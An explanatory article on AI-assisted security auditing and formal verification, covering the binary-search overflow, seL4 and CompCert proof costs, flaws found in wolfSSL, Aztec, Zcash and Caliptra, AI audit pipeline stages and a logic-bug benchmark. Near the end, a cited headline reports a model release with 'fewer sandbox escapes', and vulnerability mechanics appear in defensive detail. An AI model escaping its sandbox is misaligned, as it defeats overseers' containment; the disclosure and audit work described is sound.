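# Using AI to verify security-critical software: audits, formal proofs and their limits in large codebases

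## Testing, auditing and proving: three ways to check software

Software verification means checking that a program does what it should. The standard is stricter for security-critical software, such as an operating-system kernel, a cryptographic library or the code that decides who may read which file, because an attacker will look for an input that makes the program fail and supply it on purpose. Programmers can test the program by running it, audit it by reading its source code for mistakes, or prove mathematically that it behaves as required. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, are now used for all three. Whether an AI system's search for bugs can replace a proof or only accompany one depends first on what each method can establish.

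Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Fuzzing automates the choice of inputs. A tool generates very many of them and runs the program on each to see whether any makes it fail. A library does not run by itself, so the tester writes a fuzz target, a small program that passes the generated inputs to one of the library's entry points. Fuzzing finds only failures that the tool can detect, usually crashes. A logic bug breaks a rule the program should follow, for example by showing one user another user's files. It may not cause a crash, in which case a fuzzer will miss it unless somebody has written a check for that rule.

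An audit is a search of source code for security bugs. In an AI audit, a language model does the search and reports what it finds. The model works as an agent, running in a loop where it can read files, run programs and act on the results. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post from the formal methods company Galois, explains that a chatbot typically gives one answer to one request, while an agent breaks the request into smaller tasks and carries them out. When asked why a proof fails, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code might search for the right file, read the surrounding text, run the build, study the error messages, propose a change and run the build again. In an audit, an agent might use the same loop to investigate a length that comes from a network packet. It would look up every place where the code relies on that length, write an input that should trigger a bug, and run the program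 on it.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that code meets its specification for every input the specification covers. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the code must do or never do. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. A small part of that program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects the finished proof. The checker only has to implement the rules of logic correctly, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out, so nobody needs to trust the person or program that wrote the proof. They do need to trust the proof's trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it claims: the specification, the mathematical description of the machine, the assumptions, the checker, and any code that the proof leaves out. The trusted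 base is therefore the first place to look for bugs in verified software.

### Binary search and its midpoint

A short and famous bug shows how the methods differ. Binary search looks up a value in a sorted array. It keeps two positions, lo and hi, which bracket the stretch where the value can still be, compares the value with the element halfway between them, and discards the half that cannot contain it. The halfway position is the obvious average:

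mid = (lo + hi) / 2

The largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Suppose a caller restricts the search to positions 1,500,000,000 to 2,000,000,000 of a very large array. Both positions and their average are below this limit, but their sum, 3,500,000,000, is above it. The sum wraps around to 3,500,000,000 − 2³² = −794,967,296, and half of that is −397,483,648. No array has an element at that position, so a Java program stops with an error, while a C program reads outside the array, with unpredictable results.

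Joshua Bloch, then an engineer at Google, made the bug widely known. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reports that his own binary search in Java's standard library had contained the faulty line for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The same line went unnoticed for two decades in Jon Bentley's well-known textbook *Programming Pearls*, even though Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it.

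Ordinary tests pass because the sum overflows only on arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, which take up over four gigabytes at four bytes an element. A programmer testing binary search will try an empty array, an array with one element, a missing value and a value at either end, and the faulty program handles all of these correctly. The tests can execute every line of the function without triggering the bug. A fuzz target that builds arrays out of generated bytes will usually miss the bug too, because it hardly ever builds an array that large. If the target instead feeds two random positions straight to the midpoint line and checks that the result lies between them, about half of all pairs overflow, so fuzzing finds the bug within a few runs. Whether fuzzing finds this bug therefore depends almost entirely on which entry point and which check a person picked.

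The formula is mathematically correct, so a reviewer cannot find the fault from the line alone. The reviewer must know that lo and hi are 32-bit integers, ask how large the array can get, and realise that an intermediate value can fall outside the 32-bit range even when both inputs and the correct result are within it. A language model would very likely recognise this line because it is famous, but to find the same mistake in an unfamiliar formula, it would have to reason through these steps.

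The line can be proved either correct or incorrect, depending on how the prover defines an integer. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, presents a binary search with this midpoint and proves it correct. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that must hold every time the program reaches a given point. In this case, the value must not occur outside the stretch from lo to hi. The invariant holds at the start, when the stretch is the whole array. Each pass through the loop preserves it, because in a sorted array the discarded half cannot contain the value. When the stretch is empty, the value is therefore not in the array.

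This proof is correct. Dafny's integers are unbounded, as LEAP at Chapman explains in its course notes with the same example, so lo + hi cannot overflow in a Dafny program. The error comes when a programmer rewrites the algorithm with 32-bit integers and assumes that the proof still applies. In Communications of the ACM, Bertrand Meyer quotes Bentley's own remark that the proof was unfinished by some standards, because it left open whether the program was free of runtime errors such as word overflow.

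Gobra, a verifier for the language Go, lets one watch the verdict change. By default it ignores overflow, and in the Viper Project's *Binary Search* tutorial it finds no errors in an annotated version of the algorithm. The Viper Project's *Overflow Checking* page then switches the check on, with 64-bit integers and an array of the greatest possible length, and Gobra rejects the program with the message that (lowElement + highElement) / 2 might cause an integer overflow. The remedy is to compute

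mid = lo + (hi − lo) / 2

and Gobra accepts that. The reason fits in a few lines. Write M for the largest integer the machine can hold, and assume 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ M. Then hi − lo lies between 0 and M, so the subtraction cannot overflow. Half of hi − lo is no greater than hi − lo itself, so adding it to lo gives at most hi, which is at most M. Every intermediate value stays in range, and the midpoint always lies between lo and hi. For the pair above it comes to 1,750,000,000.

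### What a finding establishes and what a proof establishes

A failed test or a confirmed audit finding shows that a program does not behave as required on at least one input. A proof shows that it behaves as required on every input the specification admits. Passing tests can establish the same thing only if they cover all of those inputs.

Testing every input is rarely possible. There are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of 32-bit positions with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 73 years. That would check only one line of arithmetic, without considering the contents of the array. The argument about M covers all those pairs at once. An audit that finds no bugs is evidence that the code is sound, but it does not establish that P holds everywhere. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the audit was to find a bug if there had been one.

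However, the proof covers only P, and somebody has to write P down. The Dafny guide gives the example of an absolute value function whose specification says only that the result is never negative. A function that returns 0 for every input also meets that specification, and Dafny accepts it. The specification needs further clauses, stating that the result equals x or −x, before only the real absolute value will pass. A proof of binary search has a similar problem when the specification treats positions as mathematical integers. The proof is valid, but it applies to a slightly different program from the one that runs.

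Bloch concluded that a proof is not enough and that programmers must also test their code. An error in his own correction supports this. The fix he first proposed for C and C++ added two signed integers, and the C standard leaves the result undefined if the sum overflows. A reader at Nokia pointed this out, and Bloch amended the post in February 2008, more than a year and a half after publishing it.

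### Two families of proof tool

In a proof assistant, a person builds the proof step by step. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a series of transitions between proof states, each consisting of the goals still to be proved and the assumptions available for proving them. The user applies a tactic, a command such as "simplify" or "split into cases", and the assistant replaces the current goal with simpler ones, or removes it if the tactic has proved it. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Rocq then builds a full proof object from the commands, and a small kernel checks it again from the beginning, as Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. Isabelle and Lean also allow the user to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A theorem "proved" this way is only an assumption, so an audit of a proof should begin by searching for that word.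 The team behind the verified operating-system kernel seL4 measured its progress by counting the remaining uses of "sorry", and removed the last one from its correctness proof on 29 July 2009.

Dafny belongs to the other family, as do Gobra and Verus, which does similar work for Rust. The programmer writes annotations next to the code: preconditions that must hold when a function starts, postconditions that must hold when it returns, and invariants for its loops. The tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver such as Z3, so no one has to write the individual proof steps. For standard kinds of bugs, the user may not need annotations. SBV, a Haskell library that uses such a solver, reports the 32-bit overflow from the midpoint formula alone.

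Dafny also checks one method at a time, relying only on the annotations of other methods and ignoring their bodies. This is a large part of why it runs at a reasonable speed, but it means the annotations must state everything a caller needs. Failures can also be hard to interpret, because an error may mean that the code is wrong or that the solver could not find a proof of something true. In the Viper Project's tutorial, for example, Gobra reports that a postcondition might not hold for a binary search whose only defect at that stage is a missing invariant.

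The families also differ in what one has to trust. A proof assistant can use any method to search for a proof, because the kernel checks the result. With an annotated language, one must normally also trust the solver and the translation into formulas, both of which are large programs. In 2010, a user reported on the mailing list of Frama-C, a verifier for C, that binary search with the faulty midpoint no longer passed verification under a new release of the solver Alt-Ergo. Virgile (2010) explained that this was good news because the sum can overflow, so the proof obligations should fail. If the new solver caused the change, the old one had been accepting a false statement.

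More automated verification tools tend to be less general. Galois notes that solvers are predictable enough for Amazon to run them a billion times a day in the access controls of its storage service, but they handle only a simple logical language. Proof assistants can express almost any mathematics, but have traditionally required years of expert labour. Language-model agents have begun to take over that labour.

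### What a proof cost before AI

The standard example of formally verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel cut down to the few functions that must run with full privileges. Its proof works by refinement, showing that the C code can do only what an abstract specification of the kernel permits. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof has 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. The proof left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code, which is why Trustworthy Systems, the group that maintains the project's pages, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified. The proof therefore has about 27 lines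 for each verified line of C.

CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, took less work. Leroy proved that whenever the compiler accepts a program that performs no undefined operation, the compiled code behaves exactly as the source prescribes. The development took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler's algorithms make up 14% of those lines, the formal definitions of the languages 10%, and the correctness proof 76%, or five to six lines of proof per line of compiler. Leroy saved some effort by writing the compiler in Coq's own language, so he didn't need a separate logic for reasoning about C code. He also avoided some of the hardest proofs. For example, unverified code assigns variables to processor registers, and a small verified routine checks each assignment and aborts the compilation if it is wrong.

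CompCert's ratio may be the exception for systems code. Ahn and colleagues cite nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code in CertiKOS, another verified kernel.

The seL4 project also produced a rare count of the defects its proof uncovered. Before the proof about the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had turned up 16 defects in the code. The proof turned up another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and Klein and colleagues report that in many cases the defects could crash the kernel or open a security hole. The gap is striking for code that people were already using, but it somewhat overstates the proof's advantage, since students building things on a kernel are not trying to break it, and a determined team of testers or auditors would surely have found more than 16.

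Klein and colleagues expected that a second kernel, with the tools and experience in place, would need about 6 person-years of proof instead of 11. At those two rates, a codebase of 500,000 lines would take between 400 and 730 person-years, which is probably an underestimate. Most of the effort in the main stage of the seL4 proof went into invariants, and an invariant about a shared data structure must hold after every operation in the kernel, including unrelated ones. Each new feature adds invariants that all the existing code must preserve, so the proof effort is likely to grow faster than the code.

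## Choosing what to verify: code on which a whole system's trust rests

Nobody will prove an entire codebase of 500,000 lines correct at the rates of the seL4 proof, and auditors also have to choose where to start. Some code matters more than the rest. A web browser, for example, plays video and checks the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. A bug in the video player may be serious, but browsers usually run such code with few privileges, so an attacker needs another bug to get further. But if the certificate check accepts a forgery, the attacker can impersonate any site. This check is trust-critical, meaning that its failure breaks the security of the whole system even if all the other code is correct. Code that handles secret keys, verifies cryptographic proofs, or decides which software a device may start or install is usually trust-critical too.

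Most systems have several trust-critical components, and all of them must be sound. If each of k components is independently sound with probability p, the probability that all are sound is pᵏ. For p = 0.99 and k = 30, this is about 0.74, so there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one component has a fatal flaw. For the whole system to reach 0.99, each component would need a probability of about 0.9997, or one failure in 3,000.

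Treating the components as independent is a simplification, since they share authors and libraries. Without that assumption, the probability can lie anywhere from 0.70, if no two components ever fail together, to 0.99, if they always do. The value of p is also only an illustration. Still, the formula gives some guidance on where to spend effort. Proving one of the thirty components correct raises the probability only from 0.740 to 0.747. Proving twenty of them correct raises it to 0.90, as does redesigning the system to depend on ten components instead of thirty. If one component is much weaker than the rest, say 0.80, the probability falls to 0.60, and proving that component correct brings it back to 0.75.

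### The wolfSSL certificate flaw

wolfSSL is a software library for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. A server identifies itself with a certificate, which ties its name to a public key, and a certificate authority vouches for the certificate by signing it. To check the signature, the library computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the certificate's contents, and uses the authority's public key to test whether the signature matches the digest. Everyone may know the public key. Security depends on the fact that only the authority has the private key that produces matching signatures.

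In March 2026, Anthropic's model Claude found that wolfSSL could accept a signature that had nothing to do with the certificate. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the function that confirms signatures chose how to compute the digest from the algorithm named in the certificate, which an attacker can write, but chose how to test the signature from the type of the authority's key. It never checked that the algorithm and key type matched. For some algorithms, the library deliberately skips the separate digest step, so in a mismatched case the signature test received an empty digest. The test rejected digests that were too long but had no minimum length, so it didn't reject the empty one.

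With an empty digest, the result no longer depended on the certificate's contents. According to Anthropic, an attacker could forge a certificate for any website using only the authority's public key, and any wolfSSL client would accept it. wolfSSL's developers also rated the flaw critical, but in their release note, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, they described it more mildly as reducing the security of certificate-based authentication. The vulnerability record from wolfSSL (2026) adds that the attacker must know the authority's public key. This excludes hardly anyone, because authorities publish those keys.

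The flaw affected versions from 3.12.0 up to but not including 5.9.1, in builds that combined certain signature algorithms. The developers released the corrected version on 8 April, 13 days after Anthropic's report. According to an updated entry from wolfSSL, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation as of 21 April.

The design was sound, but the code failed to enforce the minimum digest sizes set by FIPS 186, the US federal signature standard. An ordinary audit of a TLS library would certainly include this function, so the flaw probably survived so many releases because each part looks right when read alone, rather than because it was out of scope. The digest step has a legitimate exception, and the signature test does its arithmetic correctly. A fuzzer would not detect the flaw either, because nothing crashes.

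A proof could have missed the flaw for the same reason. If the specification had covered only the arithmetic of the signature test, the proof would have succeeded on the faulty library. The proof would have failed if the specification had required the function to accept a certificate only when the authority's key validates a signature over that certificate's contents. Even a precondition that the signature test receive a digest of at least the standard's minimum length would have exposed the problem, because the calling function could not have guaranteed it. Anthropic proposed that the calling function reject mismatched algorithms before doing anything else and that the signature test reject an empty digest.

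### A missing equation in Aztec's circuit

Some payment systems rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning the private facts behind it. For example, a payer can prove that they have enough money for a payment without revealing their balance. "Proof" has a narrower meaning here than in formal verification, because a zero-knowledge proof establishes one statement about particular data and doesn't show that the software is correct for all inputs.

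Developers express the statement as a circuit, which here means a list of equations called constraints. The person making the proof, the prover, chooses values for the private variables, and the verifier accepts the proof if those values satisfy every constraint. A variable in a circuit can hold any value the constraints allow, whereas one in an ordinary program holds the value an earlier line assigned to it.

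Suppose a circuit should show that the prover knows a number x for which x² = p and x + 3 = q, where p and q are public. The statement is true for p = 49 and q = 10, because x can be 7, but false for p = 49 and q = 5, because x would have to be 2, and 2² is 4. Now suppose the programmer represents x with two variables, x₁ in the first equation and x₂ in the second, and forgets the constraint x₁ = x₂. The values x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 2 satisfy both equations, so the verifier accepts the false statement. Ordinary tests will still pass, because honest provers use the same number for both variables.

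Aztec 2.0, a retired system for private payments on the Ethereum blockchain, had this mistake in a circuit that protected real money. Aztec recorded users' money as notes in a ledger and summarised the ledger in a single number called the root. To withdraw, a user had to prove that their notes were in the ledger and belonged to them. A contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain, then compared the root in the proof with its own copy and paid out if the two matched.

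BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) traces the fault to an emergency withdrawal function, intended for users whose operator had stopped working. Its circuit entered the root as two variables. The circuit used one to look up the notes and passed the other to the contract for comparison, but no constraint made them equal. The circuit therefore did not ensure that the notes existed in the contract's own ledger. In June 2026, an attacker proved ownership of invented notes in an invented ledger while giving the contract the genuine root. The contract paid out about $2.2 million, mostly in ether, Ethereum's currency.

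The original fault was in the code, but by the time of the theft it was also a deployment problem. Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* reports that the developers had removed the circuit from their source code years earlier. The verifier on the blockchain still held the key for checking that circuit's proofs, so it kept accepting them. Aztec Labs, the company behind the system, had given up all administrative control in April 2024 and could not intervene. The next morning, someone else took the last 0.76 ether by a different route. During the shutdown, somebody had registered a standard developer test account as an authorised operator, a configuration fault that reading the circuit would not reveal.

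A circuit audit of the usual scope should look for missing constraints, and BlockSec recommends checking systematically that every public value is tied to the internal value it represents. But an audit of the current source code could not have found this missing constraint, because the code no longer contained the circuit. A proof that every set of values satisfying the constraints makes the public statement true would have failed on the original circuit, but someone would have had to attempt it before deployment.

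Accounts of the thefts sometimes mix up two incidents. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (Chaliasos, 2026) places both in Aztec Connect, a later Aztec product. BlockSec's *Newsletter* (2026) reports that the 14 June theft from Aztec Connect exploited a mismatch between the proof and the contract in the number of transactions, and that the missing root constraint was in the older Private Rollup Bridge.

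The same kind of omission turned up that month in Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private transactions. The circuit of its Orchard payment pool had lacked an equality constraint since May 2022, and BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) says the gap could have allowed undetectable counterfeiting. Zcash's developers fixed it in an emergency upgrade on 3 June. Zcash's founder, quoted in Blockhead's *Claude AI Finds Critical Vulnerability in Zcash* (2026), said there was no cryptographic way to prove whether anyone had exploited it before then. The absence of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that such a component is sound.

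CryptoSlate's *AI-assisted Zcash flaw exposes the supply integrity gap* attributes the discovery to a targeted review of the circuit with Claude Opus 4.8 and a custom audit pipeline. This account comes from Shielded Labs, an organisation that works on Zcash, and Zcash has not independently verified the AI's contribution. Conventional audits can catch such faults too. The auditing firm zkSecurity found a badly constrained comparison in a private trading system, and its *Underconstrained Comparison Can Be Exploited to Drain Funds* describes how an attacker might have used the flaw to take the system's entire balance of any token.

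### When the fault is in the setup, the scheme or the memory

Groth16 is a widely used kind of zero-knowledge proof. Before anyone can use a Groth16 circuit, its operators must run a setup procedure that generates the keys for making and checking proofs. In 2026, hackers exploited two live systems whose operators had not finalised the setup correctly. Chaliasos reports that well-meaning hackers used the flaw to rescue about $1.5 million from one system, while the other lost 5 ether. The fault was in the configuration, so even a correct formal proof about the circuits would not have ruled it out. Chaliasos says that audits usually exclude the setup, although a very simple prompt to a language model detects the problem at once. This is not a neutral assessment, because Chaliasos's company sells an AI auditing tool, but comparing a deployed key with a known default value is so easy that the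 exclusion is hard to justify.

THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, lost $10.8 million in May 2026. Its vaults used GG20, a threshold signature scheme in which several parties each hold part of a key and enough of them must cooperate to sign. Chaliasos attributes the loss to a known vulnerability in GG20. If so, the fault was in the design, and code proven to implement GG20 faithfully would still have been vulnerable. An audit that only compared the code with the scheme's description would also have missed the problem. The auditor also needed to check published research to see whether the scheme was still considered safe.

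Key handling can also fail in the code even when the design is sound. SecondFi, a browser wallet, signed transactions with Ed25519, a standard signature algorithm that derives a fresh secret value for each signature. The wallet's own implementation left the secret input out of that derivation, so anyone could recover a user's private key from public records. BlockSec's newsletter puts the loss at about $2.4 million from 374 wallets. An ordinary cryptographic audit or a proof against the Ed25519 standard would cover this step. Testing whether the signatures were valid would not have caught the error, because the faulty signatures were valid.

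Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a component inside a larger chip that checks the firmware before the chip runs it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that an AI audit by Anthropic, part of an experiment on finding logic bugs, found a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could let unverified firmware run. The developers fixed it before Anthropic published its results.

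Help Net Security does not identify the flaw by number, but a vulnerability record from Caliptra (2026) closely matches the description. The update code did not check the address of the memory area holding the new firmware. An attacker could therefore direct it to unprotected memory and change the firmware after it was checked but before it was loaded. The chip would still report the fingerprint of the version it had checked. The record rates the severity as moderate, at 5.6 out of 10, because the attacker must already control the firmware of another processor on the chip. That makes an attack less likely, but a root of trust is meant partly to withstand attacks from other processors that have been compromised.

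The fault was in code that any audit of secure boot should cover. Whether a proof would have caught it depends on how the proof models memory. Proofs about a single program commonly assume that memory changes only when that program writes to it. Under this assumption, the firmware the program loads is always the firmware it checked, so the faulty code would pass. To catch the fault, the proof would have to allow for a second processor writing to the same memory.

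A separate record from Caliptra (2026), which credits NVIDIA, describes another way to bypass the firmware check, in which the code misinterpreted a function's return value during an update. The same security guarantee failed twice within a few months, which suggests that the update path deserves more attention than its size implies.

### Locating the trust-critical code

These cases suggest how to find the code that matters before an audit or proof begins. The first step is to list what the system must guarantee, in statements specific enough to be checked and found false, such as "The router runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed" rather than "The router is secure." A talk at AI Engineer (2026), a software developers' conference, describes a six-step routine for AI audits that starts similarly, with a threat model, a statement of the risks that matter.

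The next step is to trace which code each promise depends on. This is easiest to do backwards from the action that would break the promise. For the router, that action is starting a piece of firmware. The decision to start it depends on the signature check, the stored public key, the memory that holds the new firmware, every processor that can write to that memory, and any debugging switch that disables the check. The trace must include data and settings as well as code, or it will miss an unfinalised setup or a forgotten test account. It must also follow the deployed version. zkSecurity's *Zcash Orchard* (2026), a review of Zcash's circuit after the emergency repair, lists the exact software releases in its scope. Someone still has to confirm that those releases are the ones in use.

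Developers can draw the boundary by asking, for each component, whether the promise would still hold if an attacker replaced that component with any code they liked. If it would, the component can stay outside. The router's web page for uploading updates is outside if it only passes a file to the code that checks it. If the web page's process can alter the file after the check, the process belongs inside unless the developers remove that ability.

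The next step is to count the lines of code inside the boundary, including those in libraries. At the seL4 rates, proving 5,000 lines would take about 4 to 7 person-years without AI. If there are 100,000 lines, the developers should try to shrink the boundary before they decide how to split the work between proof, audit and isolation. One way is to leave a complicated component outside and have a small trusted routine check its output, as Leroy did for part of CompCert. Counting the separate components also helps, because each one added lowers the probability that all of them are sound.

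Finally, check whether a written standard exists to verify against. Standards cover some promises much better than others:

| Promise | What it depends on | Written standard |
|---|---|---|
| A client connects only to the server it asked for | Certificate and signature checks, host-name comparison, list of trusted authorities | RFC 5280 for certificates, FIPS 186-5 for signatures |
| Only the key's owner can sign | Key generation and storage, signing code, source of randomness | RFC 8032 for Ed25519 |
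| A chip runs only approved firmware | Boot and update code, memory protection, stored keys | The Caliptra specification, on chips that use it |
| Nobody can withdraw another person's money | Circuit, verification key, contract, list of operators | Usually none that covers the whole promise |

With a standard, developers don't have to invent the rules, and auditors and provers can work from the same text. But the standard may not cover the full security guarantee. The Caliptra specification from the CHIPS Alliance, for example, explicitly leaves out parts of how a manufacturer builds the component into a chip, so the manufacturer has to check those separately.

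Where no standard exists, the developers must state the rule themselves. Category Labs, a blockchain software company, did this for a new rule about how much money an account must keep in reserve. The property to prove was that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees when the network executes it. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that writing the proof by hand in Rocq took four person-weeks in July 2025. The proof covers a mathematical model of the design and does not show that the production code follows that model.

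## Running an AI audit and checking its findings

Once developers know which code must be correct, they can have AI agents search it for mistakes. An AI audit has several stages, starting with a description of what could go wrong and ending with a report to the maintainers, who look after the software and decide what goes into it. A mistake at any stage can hide a real bug or lead to a false report, so auditors need to know how to recognize a failure at each stage.

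### From threat model to report

The main security requirement for a library that unpacks archives, such as zip files, is that it never writes a file outside the folder the user chose. In the threat model, an attacker controls the whole archive, including the file names inside it, but not the choice of folder. Without such limits, agents report attacks that require powers no realistic attacker has. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic used to scan open-source software, rated a flaw in Temporal Server as critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 (low) because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. When maintainers accept the facts of a report but dismiss its importance, the problem is usually in the threat model.

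Next, the auditors decide which files deserve the most effort. They can ask a model to score each file, say from 1 to 5, by how directly it handles an attacker's data or enforces a security rule. The code that turns a name in the archive into a location on the disk would get a 5, and the code that draws the progress bar would get a 1. A bad ranking is hard to notice because a file that no agent opens produces no reports, just like a file without bugs. The auditors can check the ranking by sending a few agents into low-scoring files picked at random. If these agents find as many bugs per file as the agents in the top-ranked files, the scores aren't helping.

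Each agent then gets its own area. In *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, the database company Materialize describes starting a fresh session for each unit of code it scans. Separate sessions stop the search from returning to the same few conspicuous functions, but they can miss a fault that lies between two areas, such as the wolfSSL flaw. Gaps can also occur because model providers block some requests to look for vulnerabilities. Materialize ran into these blocks while searching its own software. Companies can apply for an exemption. If the audit pipeline doesn't record refused requests, it will list an area as clean when no agent has examined it.

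The agent has to work out which rules the code in its area relies on and where that code might break them. In the archive library, one rule is that the name the program checks must lead to the same place as the name it later uses for writing. Suppose one function rejects any name containing "../", which means "go up one folder", and a later function converts backslashes into forward slashes. The agent would hypothesize that a name containing "..\" can pass the check and make the program write outside the intended folder. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard, which tracks vulnerabilities found by the company's models, lists a flaw of this kind in junrar, a library for RAR archives.

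The wording of the request can decide whether the agent gets this far. WorkOS, which sells login software, found a serious flaw in its own code when its engineers and a model reviewed the code together. Models given only a general request to identify security problems did not find it. The company then spelled out the reasoning that had led to the flaw, adding the steps the models missed until they found it fairly reliably. This is the company's own account of one bug, and it tuned and tested its instructions on that same bug, so the method may work less well on others. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* recommends making the model write down the invariants it assumes and then fuzzing those assumptions. A list that contains only textbook items, such as missing length checks, and no rule specific to this program also shows that the agent has not worked out what the program is for.

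A hypothesis is unconfirmed until the agent demonstrates the fault by running the program. Anthropic has its agents do this in a container, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm. For the archive library, the agent would pack a harmless file under a suspicious name, unpack the archive, and check for anything outside the chosen folder. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this for Python code in general. It infers rules from the code and documentation, writes tests that check them on many generated inputs, and runs the tests. The main danger is a test that fails although the code has no fault, for example because the agent called an internal function in a way that no real caller does, or tested a rule that the developers never intended to keep.

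Independent validation should catch such mistakes. A second agent receives the report without the conversation that led to it, so it is less likely to share the first agent's assumptions. It repeats the test on a clean copy and looks for code elsewhere that prevents the fault. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a case in which one AI reviewer in GitHub's tool warned of a crash if the app failed to find a product. Code in another file already dealt with that situation, which gave the tool a reason to drop the warning. GitHub's cheapest setting uses voting instead. Four reviewers read the same change, and the tool publishes only the findings that enough of them report, so it can discard a real bug that only one of them saw. Auditors can test a validator by mixing in reports they know are false and counting how many it approves.

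The auditors also need to remove duplicates, because one mistake in a shared function can produce a report for every place that calls it. It makes sense to merge reports that a single repair would fix. Official identifiers are a poor guide to which reports to merge, because they don't always match findings one to one. In Anthropic's list, one advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings, while one finding in the operating system FreeBSD has two vulnerability numbers. To check that they haven't merged too much, the auditors can rerun every test input after the repair. If one still triggers a fault, the merged report contained two bugs.

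The final report should state the broken rule, the affected versions and the assumptions behind the severity rating, and include the test input that triggers the fault. If the maintainers can't reproduce the fault within a few minutes, they are likely to delay handling the report.

### Twenty-one known logic bugs

Of these stages, forming the hypothesis seems to be the hardest for current models. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026), which compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs and concludes that the simplest worked best. Anthropic designed the experiment and ran it on its own models.

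In the test described by Help Net Security, the researchers collected 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression library zstd and one in Brotli, another compression library. They gave the model the source code from before each bug was fixed and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. They then ran the inputs on both the faulty and the fixed versions. If the two versions gave different results, the input had triggered the bug, and the model got credit for finding it. Each method had three runs per bug and needed only one success.

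In the blind setting, the model received only the source code and had to infer the rule that the code broke. In the informed setting, the researchers also gave it the rule. Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, found the following numbers of bugs:

| Method | What it involves | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | The model reads the code, forms hypotheses and tests them | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
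| Informal correctness proof | The model argues in prose that the code keeps its rules, and looks for a step that fails | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | The model helps a fuzzer generate and check inputs | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| LLM-driven symbolic execution | The model directs an engine that treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that break a rule | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

Fuzzing did badly because logic bugs rarely cause a crash. Knowing the rule barely helped, perhaps because random inputs rarely reach the unusual case that breaks it. More surprisingly, in the informed setting the model had already found 13 of the bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two. Requiring a particular tool to confirm every finding can therefore throw away many real bugs.

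Comparing the two settings helps show which step is harder for the model. To find a logic bug, it must think of the right rule, with probability h, and then find an input that breaks it. If c is the probability of the second step once the model has the rule, the probability of finding the bug is h × c. In the informed setting, the model is given the rule, so h is 1 and the code-review result gives c = 20/21, or about 0.95. The blind result is 11/21, or about 0.52, which makes h about 0.55. By this estimate, Mythos 5 failed to think of the right rule for nearly half the bugs, but almost always found the violation once it had the rule.

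This probably understates h, because giving the model only the broken rule, out of the program's many, also hinted at roughly where to look. In a real audit, nobody can supply only the broken rule. The developers might write down 200 rules, and the agent would have to check them all, though most checks would find nothing. Still, the results suggest that writing rules down is one of the most useful things developers can do before an audit, even if they never turn them into a formal specification.

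With only 21 bugs, the percentages are rough. If the bugs were a random sample, the true blind success rate of code review could plausibly be between 32% and 72%, so the difference between 11 and 8 is weak evidence that either method is better. The scoring was also generous. The model could submit a thousand inputs without penalty for useless ones, and the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule. A maintainer would not accept a thousand guesses for one bug. The experiment measured how often a model can find a bug, but not how many false reports would come with it.

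In a separate search for unknown bugs, informal proofs did better than their blind score would suggest. They found several dozen type-safety problems in the Rust compiler, including one that let code written entirely in Rust's safe subset read memory the program had already freed. They also found more than 100 bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs can run safely inside the kernel. The compiler and the verifier are each meant to enforce a well-known rule, so what to prove may have been clear from the start. That would make these searches closer to the informed setting than to the blind one. Agentic code review found a flaw in macOS that could give a local user full control of the computer.

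### Newer models and remembered bugs

The researchers also ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Claude Opus 4.5 found five. Claude Mythos 5.2, whose release Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, found 15. The choice of model therefore matters at least as much as the choice between code review and informal proof, and a developer can learn little from a year-old audit about what a current model would find.

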